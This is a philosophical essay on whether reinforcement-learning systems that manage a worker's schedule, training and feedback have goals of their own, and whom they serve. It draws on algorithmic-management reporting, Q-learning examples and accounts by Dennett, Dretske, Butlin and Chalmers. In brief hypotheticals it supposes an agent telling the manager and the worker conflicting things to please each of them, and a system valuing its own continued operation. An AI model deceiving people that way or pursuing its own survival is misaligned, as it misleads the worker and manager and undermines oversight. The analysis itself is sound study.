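# Whether an AI that optimises a worker's long-run performance has goals of its own, and how to tell whom it serves

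## The example: a system trained to raise a worker's output over a year

Whether an artificial system can have goals of its own is a question in the philosophy of mind. AI safety, the study of how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it, has made the question practical as well. People say that a thermostat wants the room warm or that a chess program is trying to win, usually without asking how literally they mean it. The question is harder for systems that learn, because no programmer writes out in advance what they will do. Training adjusts such a system until its outputs score well, but we still have to find out what, if anything, the finished system is organised to bring about.

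Suppose an employer installs software to manage one worker. Every week the software assigns the worker's tasks and breaks, decides whether to book a day of training, and gives feedback on the work. The firm that built the software trained it to raise the worker's measured output over a year. Measured output is the number of tasks the worker logs as finished. The employer is the *operator*, which deploys the system and sets its objective. The firm that built and trained the software is the *developer*, though in other cases one company is both. The *worker* is subject to the system's decisions but does not set its objective.

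### Software that manages people

The parts of this example already exist. Software that automates some or all of a human manager's tasks is usually called "algorithmic management". For *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about its use. In the United States, 90% said their firms had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The questionnaire covered fifteen uses, including allocating schedules, monitoring fatigue and setting targets. Such tools need not contain any AI, so the figures show that the setting is common but give little evidence of how many of the systems learn.

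According to KERA News' *How algorithms wreaked havoc with these workers' schedules and cut their pay* (2026), LanguageLine Solutions (the operator) used software from NiCE (the developer) to forecast call volume and set schedules for its phone and video interpreters (the workers). One interpreter described a day with seven hours off and then an hour and a half of work in the evening. LanguageLine blamed low demand for the cuts in hours, conceded that schedules had become less predictable than normal, and said it was recalibrating the system.

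Other products give the feedback. In about 2019, the insurer MetLife used software from Cogito, a Boston company, with 1,500 call-centre staff. The NZ Herald reported that the software showed a speedometer to workers who talked too fast and a coffee cup to those who sounded sleepy. Call scoring has since spread. Pannini and Benassi (2026) report in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* that 81.3% of survey respondents in British telecoms and finance call centres face constant voice recording, typically with software that rates the call's sentiment. Union representatives there say the scores can change variable pay by up to 40%.

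### Learning from reward

The reporting on these products doesn't describe any software that learns from results that arrive months later. The standard way to build such software is reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning as an Improvement Heuristic for Real-World Production Scheduling* (2024) defines this as a type of machine learning in which an agent learns to make decisions by acting in an environment to maximise cumulative reward.

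*Smaller Batches, Bigger Gains?* (2024), which also deals with factory scheduling, sets out the usual components. A *state* describes the situation at one moment. For the scheduling and coaching system, it would cover the worker's skill, tiredness and open tasks, as far as these can be inferred from the data. An *action* is something the system can choose, such as an extra shift or a training day. Each action leads to one of several possible new states, each with a certain probability. The *reward* is a single number for taking that action in that state, in this case the output logged that week. The *policy* is the system's rule for choosing an action in each state.

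During training, the system takes actions over many trials, the developer's program computes the rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions followed by high total reward more likely. No employer would let a system test thousands of year-long schedules on a real worker, so researchers usually begin with a simulated one. After training, the policy can keep choosing actions whether or not anyone still computes the reward.

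The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The algorithm adds up this week's reward, γ times next week's, γ² times the reward of the week after, and so on. If γ is 0, the system maximises only this week's reward, but if γ is close to 1, a reward some months away still counts.

The system might have to choose between giving a worker an extra shift and giving them a training day. The extra shift yields 10 units of output this week but tires the worker, so output falls to 6 in each of the next three weeks. The training day takes up working time, so output this week is only 6, but the worker's new skill raises it to 9 in each of the next three.

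| | This week | Each of the next three weeks | Total with γ = 0 | Total with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra shift | 10 | 6 | 10 | 24.6 |
| Training day | 6 | 9 | 6 | 28.0 |

With a discount factor of 0, the system picks the shift, which scores 10 against 6 for the training day. With a factor of 0.9, the three later weeks have weights of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, which sum to 2.439. The shift is then worth 10 + 6 × 2.439, or about 24.6, and the training day 6 + 9 × 2.439, or about 28.0, so the system picks training. The choice flips at a discount factor of roughly 0.65. Neither system has instructions specific to training, and they differ only in the discount factor, which the developer sets.

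The discount factor also determines how much the system's training counts output late in the year. At 0.9 per week, output in the last week counts for about half of one per cent of its full value, compared with about 60% at 0.99. An employer who buys a system "optimised for annual performance" may therefore get one with a discount factor of 0.9 and an effective horizon of about two months.

A system can prefer the training day without simulating the coming weeks when it chooses. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, use a standard definition in which an action's value is its immediate reward plus the expected value of the state it leads to. (They don't discount future rewards; with discounting, the second term is multiplied by the discount factor γ.) In the example, the three weeks that follow are worth about 24.4 units with a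 newly trained worker and about 16.3 with a tired one, measured from the start of those weeks. Once the system has learned such values, it only needs to compare them. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of multi-step learning is enough to create a goal.

Bastani and colleagues tested whether advice derived from such values helps people. Participants recruited online ran a virtual kitchen, assigning jobs to a chef, a sous-chef and a server, who were each faster at some jobs than others. After two rounds the chef left. The algorithm's tip for the short-staffed kitchen was to have the server cook twice. This looked wrong because the server cooked slowly, but it freed the sous-chef to plate meals later. In the last round, 19% of those who saw this tip played perfectly, against fewer than 1% in every other group, including one that received a tip chosen by experienced players. Players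 followed the experienced players' tip more readily, although it wrongly had the server cook only once. The experiment is good evidence that software can find advice that hurts performance at first and improves it later. It is weak evidence about a year of office work, because the participants were playing a game in which a good round took a few dozen steps.

### The worker as part of the state

In the training-day example, the later benefit comes from a change in the worker, whereas in the kitchen game it came from a better arrangement of tasks. The gap between 24.4 and 16.3 units is in effect the value placed on the worker's condition, and the short-sighted system multiplies that value by zero. The far-sighted system treats the worker's future condition as something to shape. This gives some reason to hope that it will manage people better, since exhausting them would lower their later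 output. For the same reason, it would favour any other change in the worker that raised later measured output, whether or not the worker would welcome it.

Researchers have built systems with this structure. *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026) describes one close to the example, software that gives health recommendations to simulated construction workers, who may or may not comply. The researchers first worked out when to make recommendations over a short horizon, but judged that this missed how the recommender and the user affect each other over time, with consequences for health, trust and productivity. They then trained policies for the long horizon by reinforcement learning on discounted reward. The simulation tracks the worker's trust in the advice, so the long-run policy can gain reward by preserving it.

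A long horizon does not help, however, if the simulation leaves out lasting effects. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes a system that divides decisions between a person and an AI while the person's accuracy falls with workload. The simulated person starts afresh in each session, to approximate a night's rest. That is a reasonable simplification for dividing up one day's work, but a system trained this way could not learn that three months of overwork wears someone down. Even the best short-run rule depends on how fast workers tire and recover, as Sariisik, Bastopcu and colleagues (2025) show by deriving the thresholds of an optimal policy in *How to Maximize Efficiency in Systems with Exhausted Workers*.

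### Four things called "its goal"

When someone says the scheduling and coaching system's goal is to raise output, they could mean any of four things. Most confusion about the subject comes from switching between these meanings.

The *operator's objective* is what the employer wants the system to bring about. Presumably that is good work through the year from someone who does not quit in the autumn, though the employer may never have spelled it out. The think tank CEPS argues in *Algorithmic management isn't the problem* (2025) that the trouble with software that manages workers is what it optimises and who decides this, and that most current systems encode the employer's side: coverage rules, predicted demand and cost ceilings. Carlos Aramayo, a hotel workers' union leader, made the same point to the US Senate about software that dictates the order in which cleaners do rooms, saying that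 its harms "are management decisions" (quoted by KERA News).

The *reward* is the number that training uses to score the system's outputs. It usually rests on a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the operator wants. Burger King offers a simple example of a proxy, from monitoring rather than training. *Burger King tests AI headsets* (Durbin, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the company was testing headsets with an OpenAI-powered voice assistant in 500 American restaurants. The assistant can track when staff say "welcome", "please" and "thank you". The company said it aimed to reinforce hospitality, and called the words one signal among many. Hospitality is the objective, and the proxy is the count of polite words, which an employee can raise without being any kinder.

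Rewards also drift from objectives for engineering reasons. In *Smaller Batches, Bigger Gains?* the developers shaped the reward around idle times because delayed rewards are hard to learn from, not because a factory manager asked for it.

The *learned goal* is the outcome, if any, that the trained system's behaviour is organised to bring about, and it may differ from the reward. A system that earned high rewards in training might be organised to raise the worker's real productivity or the number of entries in the log. As long as the two rise together, the developer can't tell from the training scores which one it is. The system might also have a collection of habits that aren't organised around any single outcome. The developer can't find the learned goal by reading the training code, which specifies only the reward.

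The *instruction in the prompt* exists only when the system is a language-model agent, a program that uses a text-generating model and can also operate tools such as email. Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the company gave Luna $100,000 and told it to open a store and make a profit. By August 2026 the store had not made a profit. Andon Labs, as the operator, had a different objective. In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders explain that they want to learn what such an agent can and cannot do, and are not trying to maximise retail margins. A shop that lost money but taught them this would serve the operator's objective and fail the instruction. The rewards that shaped Luna's behaviour were also separate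 from the instruction, since the agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had trained before Andon Labs wrote the prompt.

Luna managed a shop's staff, and its record shows that an instruction may not reliably guide behaviour. It wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Over several months it issued warnings and arranged extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. People at the company, which formally employs the shop's staff (Fortune, 2026), reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in Luna's name, answers yes to the question of whether Luna "owns the outcomes". A language model can produce that answer whether or not it has learned such a goal, so the post is weak evidence that Luna has one.

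### Final and instrumental goals

A further distinction applies across these four. A *final goal* is an outcome pursued for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is one pursued only because it helps to reach another. Most employers want output as a means to revenue, so for them it is an instrumental goal. If the scheduling and coaching system's final goal is measured output, then the worker's skill and rest are instrumental goals for the system.

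Two designs for scheduling rest differ in whether they value rest for its own sake. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), which concerns users of recommendation feeds and not employees, treats breaks as a means to maximise long-term engagement, on the argument that engagement depends on the user's well-being. *Ethically Aligned Opportunistic Scheduling for Productive Laziness* (2019) describes an agent that tells workers when to work and when to rest. This agent gives rest a weight of its own, because the operator sets how much high productivity matters compared with letting people rest.

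On most days both designs might grant the same break. They differ when rest or training no longer raises total output. Suppose the worker has given notice and will leave after next week. Even with a discount factor of 0.9, the extra shift is now worth 10 + 5.4 = 15.4, and the training day 6 + 8.1 = 14.1. The system that booked training for the same person a month ago now assigns the shift. If the worker stayed one more week, training would again be worth more, at about 21.4 against 20.3. The system's choice changes only because the worker has less time left to make up the output lost to training.

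Three questions about the system are still open. Does it have goals, or only a policy that people find it convenient to describe that way? If it does have a goal, what would make that goal the system's own and not just the employer's? And whom does it serve? When the system books the training day, the employer gets more output over the month, the worker gains a skill, and the developer gets good figures to show its customers. A system whose final goal was to stay in operation would also have reason to book it, because employers renew software that works.

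## Goals attributed from behaviour

One way to decide whether the scheduling and coaching system has goals is to look only at what it does. On this view, the system has a goal if the goal explains its behaviour, whatever its internal workings. Versions of the view differ in how much behaviour they require, and the differences show up when we apply them to simpler things. A thermostat switches the heating on when the room falls below 20°C and off when it rises above. A fixed rota is a printed list of shifts, breaks and training days that the employer drew up in January and hasn't changed since. The rota may be a good one, and might even contain the training days that the learning system would have chosen for an average worker.

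### Purpose as feedback

The modern form of the view comes from engineering. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that narrows the gap between how things are and a goal. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) then proposed studying any object through its output, meaning the changes it produces in its surroundings, and how this output depends on outside events.

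Rosenblueth and colleagues argued that purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which signals from the goal reach the object while it acts and restrain any output that would overshoot. They contrasted this with a machine that is set to strike a luminous target but cannot detect light. The machine may hit the target, but no signal from the target corrects its course.

The thermostat passes this test because the room's temperature controls the heating. The rota fails for the same reason as the blind machine, since it would still assign the early shifts if the worker fell ill in March. The learning system passes as long as its weekly choices depend on the worker's recent output, skill and tiredness. Its training makes no difference, so a system trained for months but able to see only the calendar would fail as the rota does.

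The learning system fits the account less neatly than the thermostat does. Feedback corrects a thermostat when the temperature is above or below its set point, but the learning system has no level of output at which it stops, so it cannot overshoot. The year's total also does not exist until December, so in March the system cannot receive a signal from it and has only an estimate of later output, as in the training-day example. Rosenblueth and colleagues did allow for prediction, as when a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. But an account built on signals and corrections has no obvious way to describe a system that pursues its goal on the basis of a mistaken estimate.

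Philosophers of biology later described goal-directed behaviour with two criteria that do not refer to feedback. *Persistence* means that the system reaches the outcome despite disturbances. *Plasticity* means that it can reach the outcome by different routes. Both come in degrees. A thermostat is persistent, because it runs the heating for longer if someone opens a window. It has very little plasticity, because it controls only one switch and can do nothing else if the boiler fails. The rota has neither property. Suppose the training provider cancels its courses. A learning system with plasticity would build the worker's skill in some other way, perhaps by pairing them with an experienced colleague, provided the developer had included that among its actions. If the system just left the training day empty, there would be less reason to say it was aiming at the year's output.

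These criteria are also too broad. They would attribute a goal to a marble in a bowl, which rolls to the bottom from any side and rolls back when someone pushes it. Requiring more plasticity would exclude the marble, but any threshold looks arbitrary. A better reason to exclude it is that attributing a goal to it adds nothing, since we can already predict where it will go from gravity and the shape of the bowl.

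### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett centred his account on this question of what we gain by mentioning goals. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of nature to its material. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its maker intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, then predict that it will do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true.

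For Dennett, an intentional system is one whose behaviour we can predict most efficiently from the intentional stance. In the passage discussed in Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), this is a practical matter, which we can settle without asking whether the object really has beliefs. Defenders of *interpretationism* go further and hold that there is no additional question to ask. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Dennett hold that having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in ways that others can suitably interpret as rational given those beliefs and desires. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) treats interpretationism as one of the two main traditions for deciding whether language models have beliefs and desires. In the other, researchers look for internal representations.

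The thermostat and the rota fail the "most efficiently" condition. We can predict the thermostat by saying that it wants the room at 20°C and believes it is at 18°C, but "on below 20, off above" is shorter and predicts just as well. The best predictor of the rota is a copy of the rota. The learning system meets the condition. A supervisor who knows only that it pursues output over a whole year, and that tired workers produce less, can predict that it will cut overtime before a busy season. To predict this from the design, the supervisor would need the trained parameters and a computer to run them on.

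An engineer who has both can predict the system's schedules without attributing goals to it, which may seem to make its goals depend on the observer. Interpretationists can reply that the engineer would get every schedule right but miss what differently trained networks have in common. Many such networks would cut overtime before the busy season, and this similarity is easy to describe in terms of output but hard to describe in terms of their parameters.

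Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definitions of desire and belief. To desire an outcome is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. Each definition relies on the other, so an observer has to attribute beliefs and desires together.

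This lets us describe mistakes. If someone puts a hot lamp beside the thermostat, the heating stays off in a cold room. We can still attribute a desire for 20°C to the thermostat if we also attribute the false belief that the room is already at that temperature. The thermostat meets the definitions, but only as a minimal case, with one fixed desire and beliefs about one quantity. The definitions give us no reason to attribute beliefs or desires to the rota, because nothing it does varies with how things are.

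Because the learning system's choices depend on both its beliefs and its desires, it is harder to infer a desire from a single choice. Suppose the system assigns the extra shift even though the training day would have produced more over the month. It may count only this week's output, which favours the shift. Or it may use a discount factor of 0.9 but wrongly expect training to raise output to 7 units a week instead of 9, so that it values the training day at about 23.1 and the shift at 24.6. A short-sighted desire with true beliefs therefore predicts the same choice as a far-sighted desire with a false belief. An observer would need to see more choices to tell them apart, such as one where the extra shift yields less this week than the training day but leaves the worker fresher. The claim that the system has a goal is a claim about a pattern of actual and possible choices.

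Some philosophers think a desire requires more than a disposition to act. *AI Wellbeing* mentions the suggestion, from Thomas Scanlon and Neil Sinhababu, that a desire also directs attention. Its example is the language agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023, which are simulated characters run by a language model. These agents consult their goals, such as one character's initial goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, when deciding whether to attend to something new. A scheduler that reads the same data fields every week would not have goals that direct its attention, however well it chose shifts. A language-model agent doing the same job might, if it looked up the worker's recent complaints before a busy period without anyone telling it to.

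### Any behaviour maximises something

A standard objection to attributing goals from behaviour is that the method rules nothing out. Economists and AI researchers often represent a goal as a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome or action, and treat an agent as pursuing the goal if it maximises the total. But anyone can write a utility function to fit any behaviour.

The fixed rota maximises a utility function that scores each week 1 if the assignments match the list and 0 if they don't. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rota scores 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or about 9.96 over 52 weeks, and no schedule can score higher. The same construction works for a manager who picks shifts by tossing a coin, if every assignment the coin could produce scores 1. Knowing only that a system maximises *some* utility function therefore doesn't help us predict what it will do next.

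The usual reply is that we should attribute a goal only when doing so gives a simple explanation that predicts well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, compare a falling apple with a person buying coffee. Gravity explains the apple's fall at least as simply as a desire to reach the ground, and plausibly better predicts what the apple would do in other circumstances. We could in principle explain the coffee purchase through the buyer's cells, but that would be vastly more complex without a large enough gain in accuracy. So we attribute a desire to the buyer but not to the apple.

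The same comparison separates the learning system from the rota. Suppose the system distinguishes five levels of skill, five levels of tiredness and the number of weeks left in the year. That makes 5 × 5 × 52 = 1,300 situations. A utility function made to fit its behaviour afterwards would need an entry for each situation, so it would be as long as a plain list of the system's choices. It is shorter to say that the system chooses whatever it expects to yield the most output. We also have to attribute beliefs to it about how training and fatigue affect output, which lengthens the explanation, but a few such beliefs cover all 1,300 situations.

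The short explanation, that the system pursues output, also yields predictions that could fail. Once the worker has given notice and has two weeks left, a system that pursues output should switch from the training day to the extra shift. If the system knows about the notice and books training anyway, we have a reason to withdraw the attribution, because a habit of booking training whenever skill is low would explain its behaviour better.

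I think this reply refutes the claim that goal attributions are always empty, but they are less secure than familiar cases suggest. We can easily guess what a chess program is trying to do because we know the game and why people build such programs. A large neural network might track some feature of the log for which a manager has no word. A manager who tested "output", "profit" and "the worker's health" as its possible goals would then get poor predictions from all three, and might conclude that the system has no goal when it has an unfamiliar one.

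It is also harder to attribute goals to a system that pursues them imperfectly. A beginner at chess is trying to win but plays badly, so an observer who assumes good play will predict the wrong moves. We can allow for errors, but each allowance lets the attributed goal fit more behaviour, and with enough allowances a desire for output would fit the rota again. Researchers have turned this trade-off into formal scores of how goal-directed a system is. Without a score, an observer can at least state the allowances before seeing the system's choices.

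### Language models that change with the prompt

The trained policy in the example is fixed, so it always gives the same choice, or the same probabilities, for the same state. A language-model agent doing the same job takes in free text, and a change of wording can change what it does. This matters because interpretationism needs a reasonably steady pattern of behaviour to interpret.

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have stable enough dispositions to act. They first consider the objection that a model only produces text, and so can hardly act at all. One answer is that some models control robots, as when Google's PaLM-E directs a robotic limb to pick out a bag of crisps. More importantly, a person who could act only through text could still have beliefs and desires. An agent that emails a worker their shifts is clearly acting on the worker.

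As evidence of planning, Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments by Mei and colleagues (2024) with games such as the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. An older ChatGPT model offered more as proposer after playing the responder. A GPT-4 version didn't change its offer, but asked for less as responder after playing the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein read this as a sign that the models can reason strategically about other players. I find it weak evidence for stable goals, because the models' behaviour also shifted with what came earlier in the conversation.

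Programs that write software offer better evidence of goals. They break an objective into parts, write code across several files, run tests and try something else when a plan fails, so they show persistence and plasticity over many steps. Goldstein and Levinstein object that users supply these agents' goals, that each session starts without memory, and that training may leave only shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. The objection about memory does not apply to every agent, since Luna, the shop manager, had a memory it could search.

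Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. If a slight change in a question can produce very different behaviour, it is hard to see the model as using many means to promote a single goal, an objection they trace to the AI researcher Murray Shanahan and others. In *Talking about large language models*, Shanahan (2024) warns more generally that a conversational agent can create the illusion of a thinking creature, though such systems are fundamentally unlike us. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, notes that chatbots look like the messaging apps people use with friends, which encourages users to think of them as human correspondents.

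Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session with a model might be a separate agent. An agent that plays chess in one session has the goal of winning and no interest in poetry, while the next day's agent might be the reverse. On this view, goals still explain behaviour within a session, which is often skilled and hard to explain otherwise. But an employer who wants a year of good management and starts a new session every Monday would have 52 agents, each lasting a week. Each may pursue annual output if prompted to, but no single agent has that goal all year. Any steadiness over the year comes from the employer's prompt and the stored records.

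They also suggest that the instability may be superficial. A model might have one underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and produce different outputs because different users want different things. On this account, some of the inconsistency is evidence of lying, since what the model says differs from what it believes. For example, the agent might tell the manager that the worker can take on more shifts and tell the worker that they deserve a rest. The two messages conflict, but both make sense as attempts to please whoever is asking.

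The emptiness objection applies here too, because "pleasing the user" can be stretched to cover anything. If the agent agrees to a double shift, it is pleasing the manager, and if it refuses, it is pleasing a manager who respects firmness. The hypothesis has content only if it makes specific predictions, for instance that the agent's estimate of the worker's fatigue will drift towards what the manager seems to hope for, and that the drift will stop when the prompt contains no hint of the manager's wishes. Goldstein and Levinstein call for research of roughly this kind, on how stable a model's strategies in games are as the prompt varies. Until there is more of it, they regard the evidence that language models have beliefs and desires as suggestive but inconclusive.

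People aren't perfectly consistent either. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses people who sincerely judge that all races are intellectually equal but tend to act as if they were not. He argues that it isn't quite right to say either that they have the belief or that they lack it. We could treat some language-model agents the same way. An agent that pursues annual output under most phrasings of its instructions, but drops it under a few, would partly have that goal. An employer deciding whether to rely on it would want to know which phrasings make it fail, but wouldn't need to settle exactly what counts as a goal.

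### Quasi-desires

The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed a way to use these attributions without accepting interpretationism. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2026), he argues that the language models people interact with are at least "quasi-agents", with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a *quasi-desire* for an outcome if an appropriate scheme of interpretation lets us interpret the system, from its behaviour, as desiring that outcome. An interpretationist would say that meeting this condition is enough for a real desire. Chalmers uses the condition only to define "quasi-desire", and takes no position on whether quasi-desires are real desires.

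A manager and a developer can agree that the scheduling system has a quasi-desire for logged output, and use that to predict what it will do when a worker gives notice, without discussing whether it has a mind. Even a critic who insists that software cannot want anything has no reason to object.

Chalmers acknowledges that the term applies even to simple systems. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat qualifies, because we can interpret it as wanting to cover the floor. The earlier objections still apply, because an appropriate scheme of interpretation has to exclude the rota and find some pattern in a system that changes with its prompt. Chalmers thinks a core of consistent behaviour is enough, even if a model is erratic elsewhere. That is plausible for a model helping someone with a puzzle, but it needs checking case by case for a system that manages a person over a year, since the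 system might be erratic in how it treats a worker who complains.

Chalmers identifies the quasi-agent with a virtual entity tied to the thread of memory that runs through a conversation, rather than with the abstract model or the hardware. In the example, the number of quasi-agents then depends on how the developer handles memory. A single quasi-agent manages the worker all year if each week's session receives the full history of the earlier ones, but there are 52 if each session starts with no history. A developer who cut the stored history to save computing costs could replace one long-lived quasi-agent with many short-lived ones without retraining the model.

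The definition of a quasi-desire leaves out how the behaviour comes about. Suppose the developer copies the learning system's choices in all 1,300 situations into a table, and a simple program looks up the right entry each week. The worker would get the same shifts, breaks and training days, and the same changes after giving notice. The table therefore has the same quasi-desires as the system it copies, although it calculates nothing about the worker's future output. A strict interpretationist will say it also has the same goals. Anyone who thinks the two differ in their goals needs an account on which goals depend on a system's history or internal workings.

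## Goals grounded in learning history and internal structure

Some philosophers would say that the lookup table lacks the goal of the system it copies, because only the original system learned anything about tired workers. On their view, a goal depends on a system's history, its internal states, or both. Fred Dretske combined both factors in a theory of action, and some recent work on machine learning starts from that theory.

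### Dretske's bird

For Dretske, an action is behaviour governed by thought. As Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the theory, an output is an action if three conditions hold:

1. The system has an internal state that correlates with some feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

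Suppose a bird pecks at whatever it comes across and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system enters a certain state whenever red pellets are in view. The good taste strengthens the link between that state and pecking, so the bird learns to eat red pellets selectively. If the state had occurred at random, pecking in that state would have brought no particular benefit, so the link would not have formed. Dretske concluded that the state now represents red pellets, and even that the bird "thinks" there are red pellets in front of it and pecks because the thought is about red pellets.

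The scheduling and coaching system can meet the same conditions. One of its internal states might correlate with the worker's tiredness, and it might learn to cut overtime when in that state because overtime for tired workers had lowered output.

A thermostat doesn't have goals on this account because it doesn't learn. It has a state that correlates with cold and switches on the heating, but the manufacturer built in that connection. Dretske's own example was the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer through a connection that evolution supplied. Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should matter if evolution or design can set up the same connection. One possible answer is that an agent needs some independence from what its designers knew. Butlin thinks a full defence would need more than this, but he grants Dretske the point for the sake of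 argument, so the learning requirement is an assumption of the account that follows.

### Functions without goals

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. The *selected-effects theory*, a mainstream view in the philosophy of biology, attributes this to the heart's history. Animals have hearts today because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive and reproduce, while the noise didn't help. This history also sets a standard of success, so a heart is malfunctioning if it pumps badly but not if it pumps silently.

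Ruth Millikan used histories of this kind to explain how a mental state can represent something, and so can be wrong about it. Nicholas Shea argues that learning from feedback can establish functions, just as natural selection can, because both preserve features because of their effects. He doesn't extend this to everything that persists because of its effects. A leaking gas hose may go unrepaired because the fumes overcome anyone who comes to fix it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function.

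On Shea's view, parts of a trained network can have functions that no programmer gave them. If training preserved a group of connections because they helped the scheduling system detect tiredness, detecting tiredness is their function.

But something can have a function without having a goal, as the heart does. We judge a part by whether it performs its function, whereas a goal belongs to a whole system, and we can judge everything the system does by it. Butlin asks what kind of learning produces a goal as well as functions.

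### Why an image classifier pursues nothing

Butlin's test case is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. It learned by *supervised learning*, in which every training example comes with the correct answer. For each image, the network assigned a probability to every category, and an algorithm then adjusted its connections to make the correct label more likely. After enough images, some internal pattern correlated with pictures of pandas and caused the output "panda". Training kept the connection between the pattern and the output because of that correlation.

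AlexNet therefore meets all three of Dretske's conditions, although it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Butlin concludes that the conditions are too weak. His argument assumes that AlexNet is not an agent, but a follower of Dretske could accept that it is a very simple one.

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised learning in two ways. The feedback is a reward, which doesn't show which output would have been correct, and the system's outputs affect its later inputs. AlexNet's answer to one picture doesn't affect the next picture, but a scheduler that assigns an extra shift this week will be scheduling a more tired worker next week.

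A common method called Q-learning deals with both differences. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each action, it corrects the estimate in the direction of the *temporal-difference error*:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new state. The sum of the first two terms is an improved estimate of the action's value, and the formula subtracts the old estimate from it. If the new estimate is higher than the old one, the error is positive and the system raises its estimate.

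The choice between the extra shift and the training day shows how this works over four weeks. Suppose every estimate starts at 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and the system tries both options once in each pass through the four weeks. To keep the numbers simple, it corrects each estimate by the whole error. (In practice, systems usually correct by a small fraction of it and need many more passes.)

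| Pass | Estimated value of the extra shift | Estimated value of the training day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 20.3 | 21.4 |
| 4 | 24.6 | 28.0 |

In the first pass the system learns only the immediate rewards. By the second, it has learned that the week after a training day yields 9 units, so the error for the training day is 6 + 0.9 × 9 − 6 = 8.1 and the estimate rises to 14.1. Each further pass carries the value of later weeks back one more week. On the third pass the estimate for the training day exceeds the estimate for the shift, although nobody programmed the system to favour training.

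Butlin calls behaviour *instrumental* when a system produces an output because it contributes to good performance over a whole episode, for instance by giving access to later rewards. An episode is a stretch of interaction, such as one simulated year. On his *instrumental view*, something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. At least some of its outputs depend selectively on its inputs, because of a process that involves learning.
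2. That process is sensitive to instrumental value. Information about how outputs affect later inputs influences it, and it functions to promote a specific form of feedback over episodes.

Butlin intends this as an account of goals too, so that all agents, and only agents, have goals in the relevant sense.

Several kinds of learning satisfy the second condition. A system can learn a model of which state follows each action and use it to search ahead. Or it can average the total reward that followed each choice over many episodes, without representing which states its actions lead to. But a program that plans with a model supplied by the programmer doesn't qualify, because it hasn't learned. A planner whose developer typed in accurate equations for fatigue and skill could produce an excellent year of schedules and still have no goal on this account.

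A system that stops learning after training still qualifies as having goals, because this depends on the process that explains its outputs. This matters for the example because a developer may well freeze the policy before selling the system.

The account also implies that the scheduling system's goal would be a high total of logged output, because the learning process promotes reward. In later slides, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin describes a common kind of training in which reward changes the network's connections only after the network has processed its input and responded, so the reward makes no difference to how the network handled that input. A network could therefore be trained on reward without representing reward at all. If it ended up organised around something that merely accompanied reward in training, then on Butlin's account, its goal would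 still be reward and it would be pursuing that goal badly, whereas an observer who went by behaviour would say that it was pursuing a different goal well.

### Three schedulers that act alike

Suppose the developer builds three versions of the system. The *far-sighted learner* uses Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.9. The *short-sighted learner* uses a discount factor of 0, which reduces the formula to R − Q(s, a), so later weeks don't affect what it learns. The *imitator* is a network trained by supervised learning to reproduce the far-sighted learner's choice in each of the 1,300 situations.

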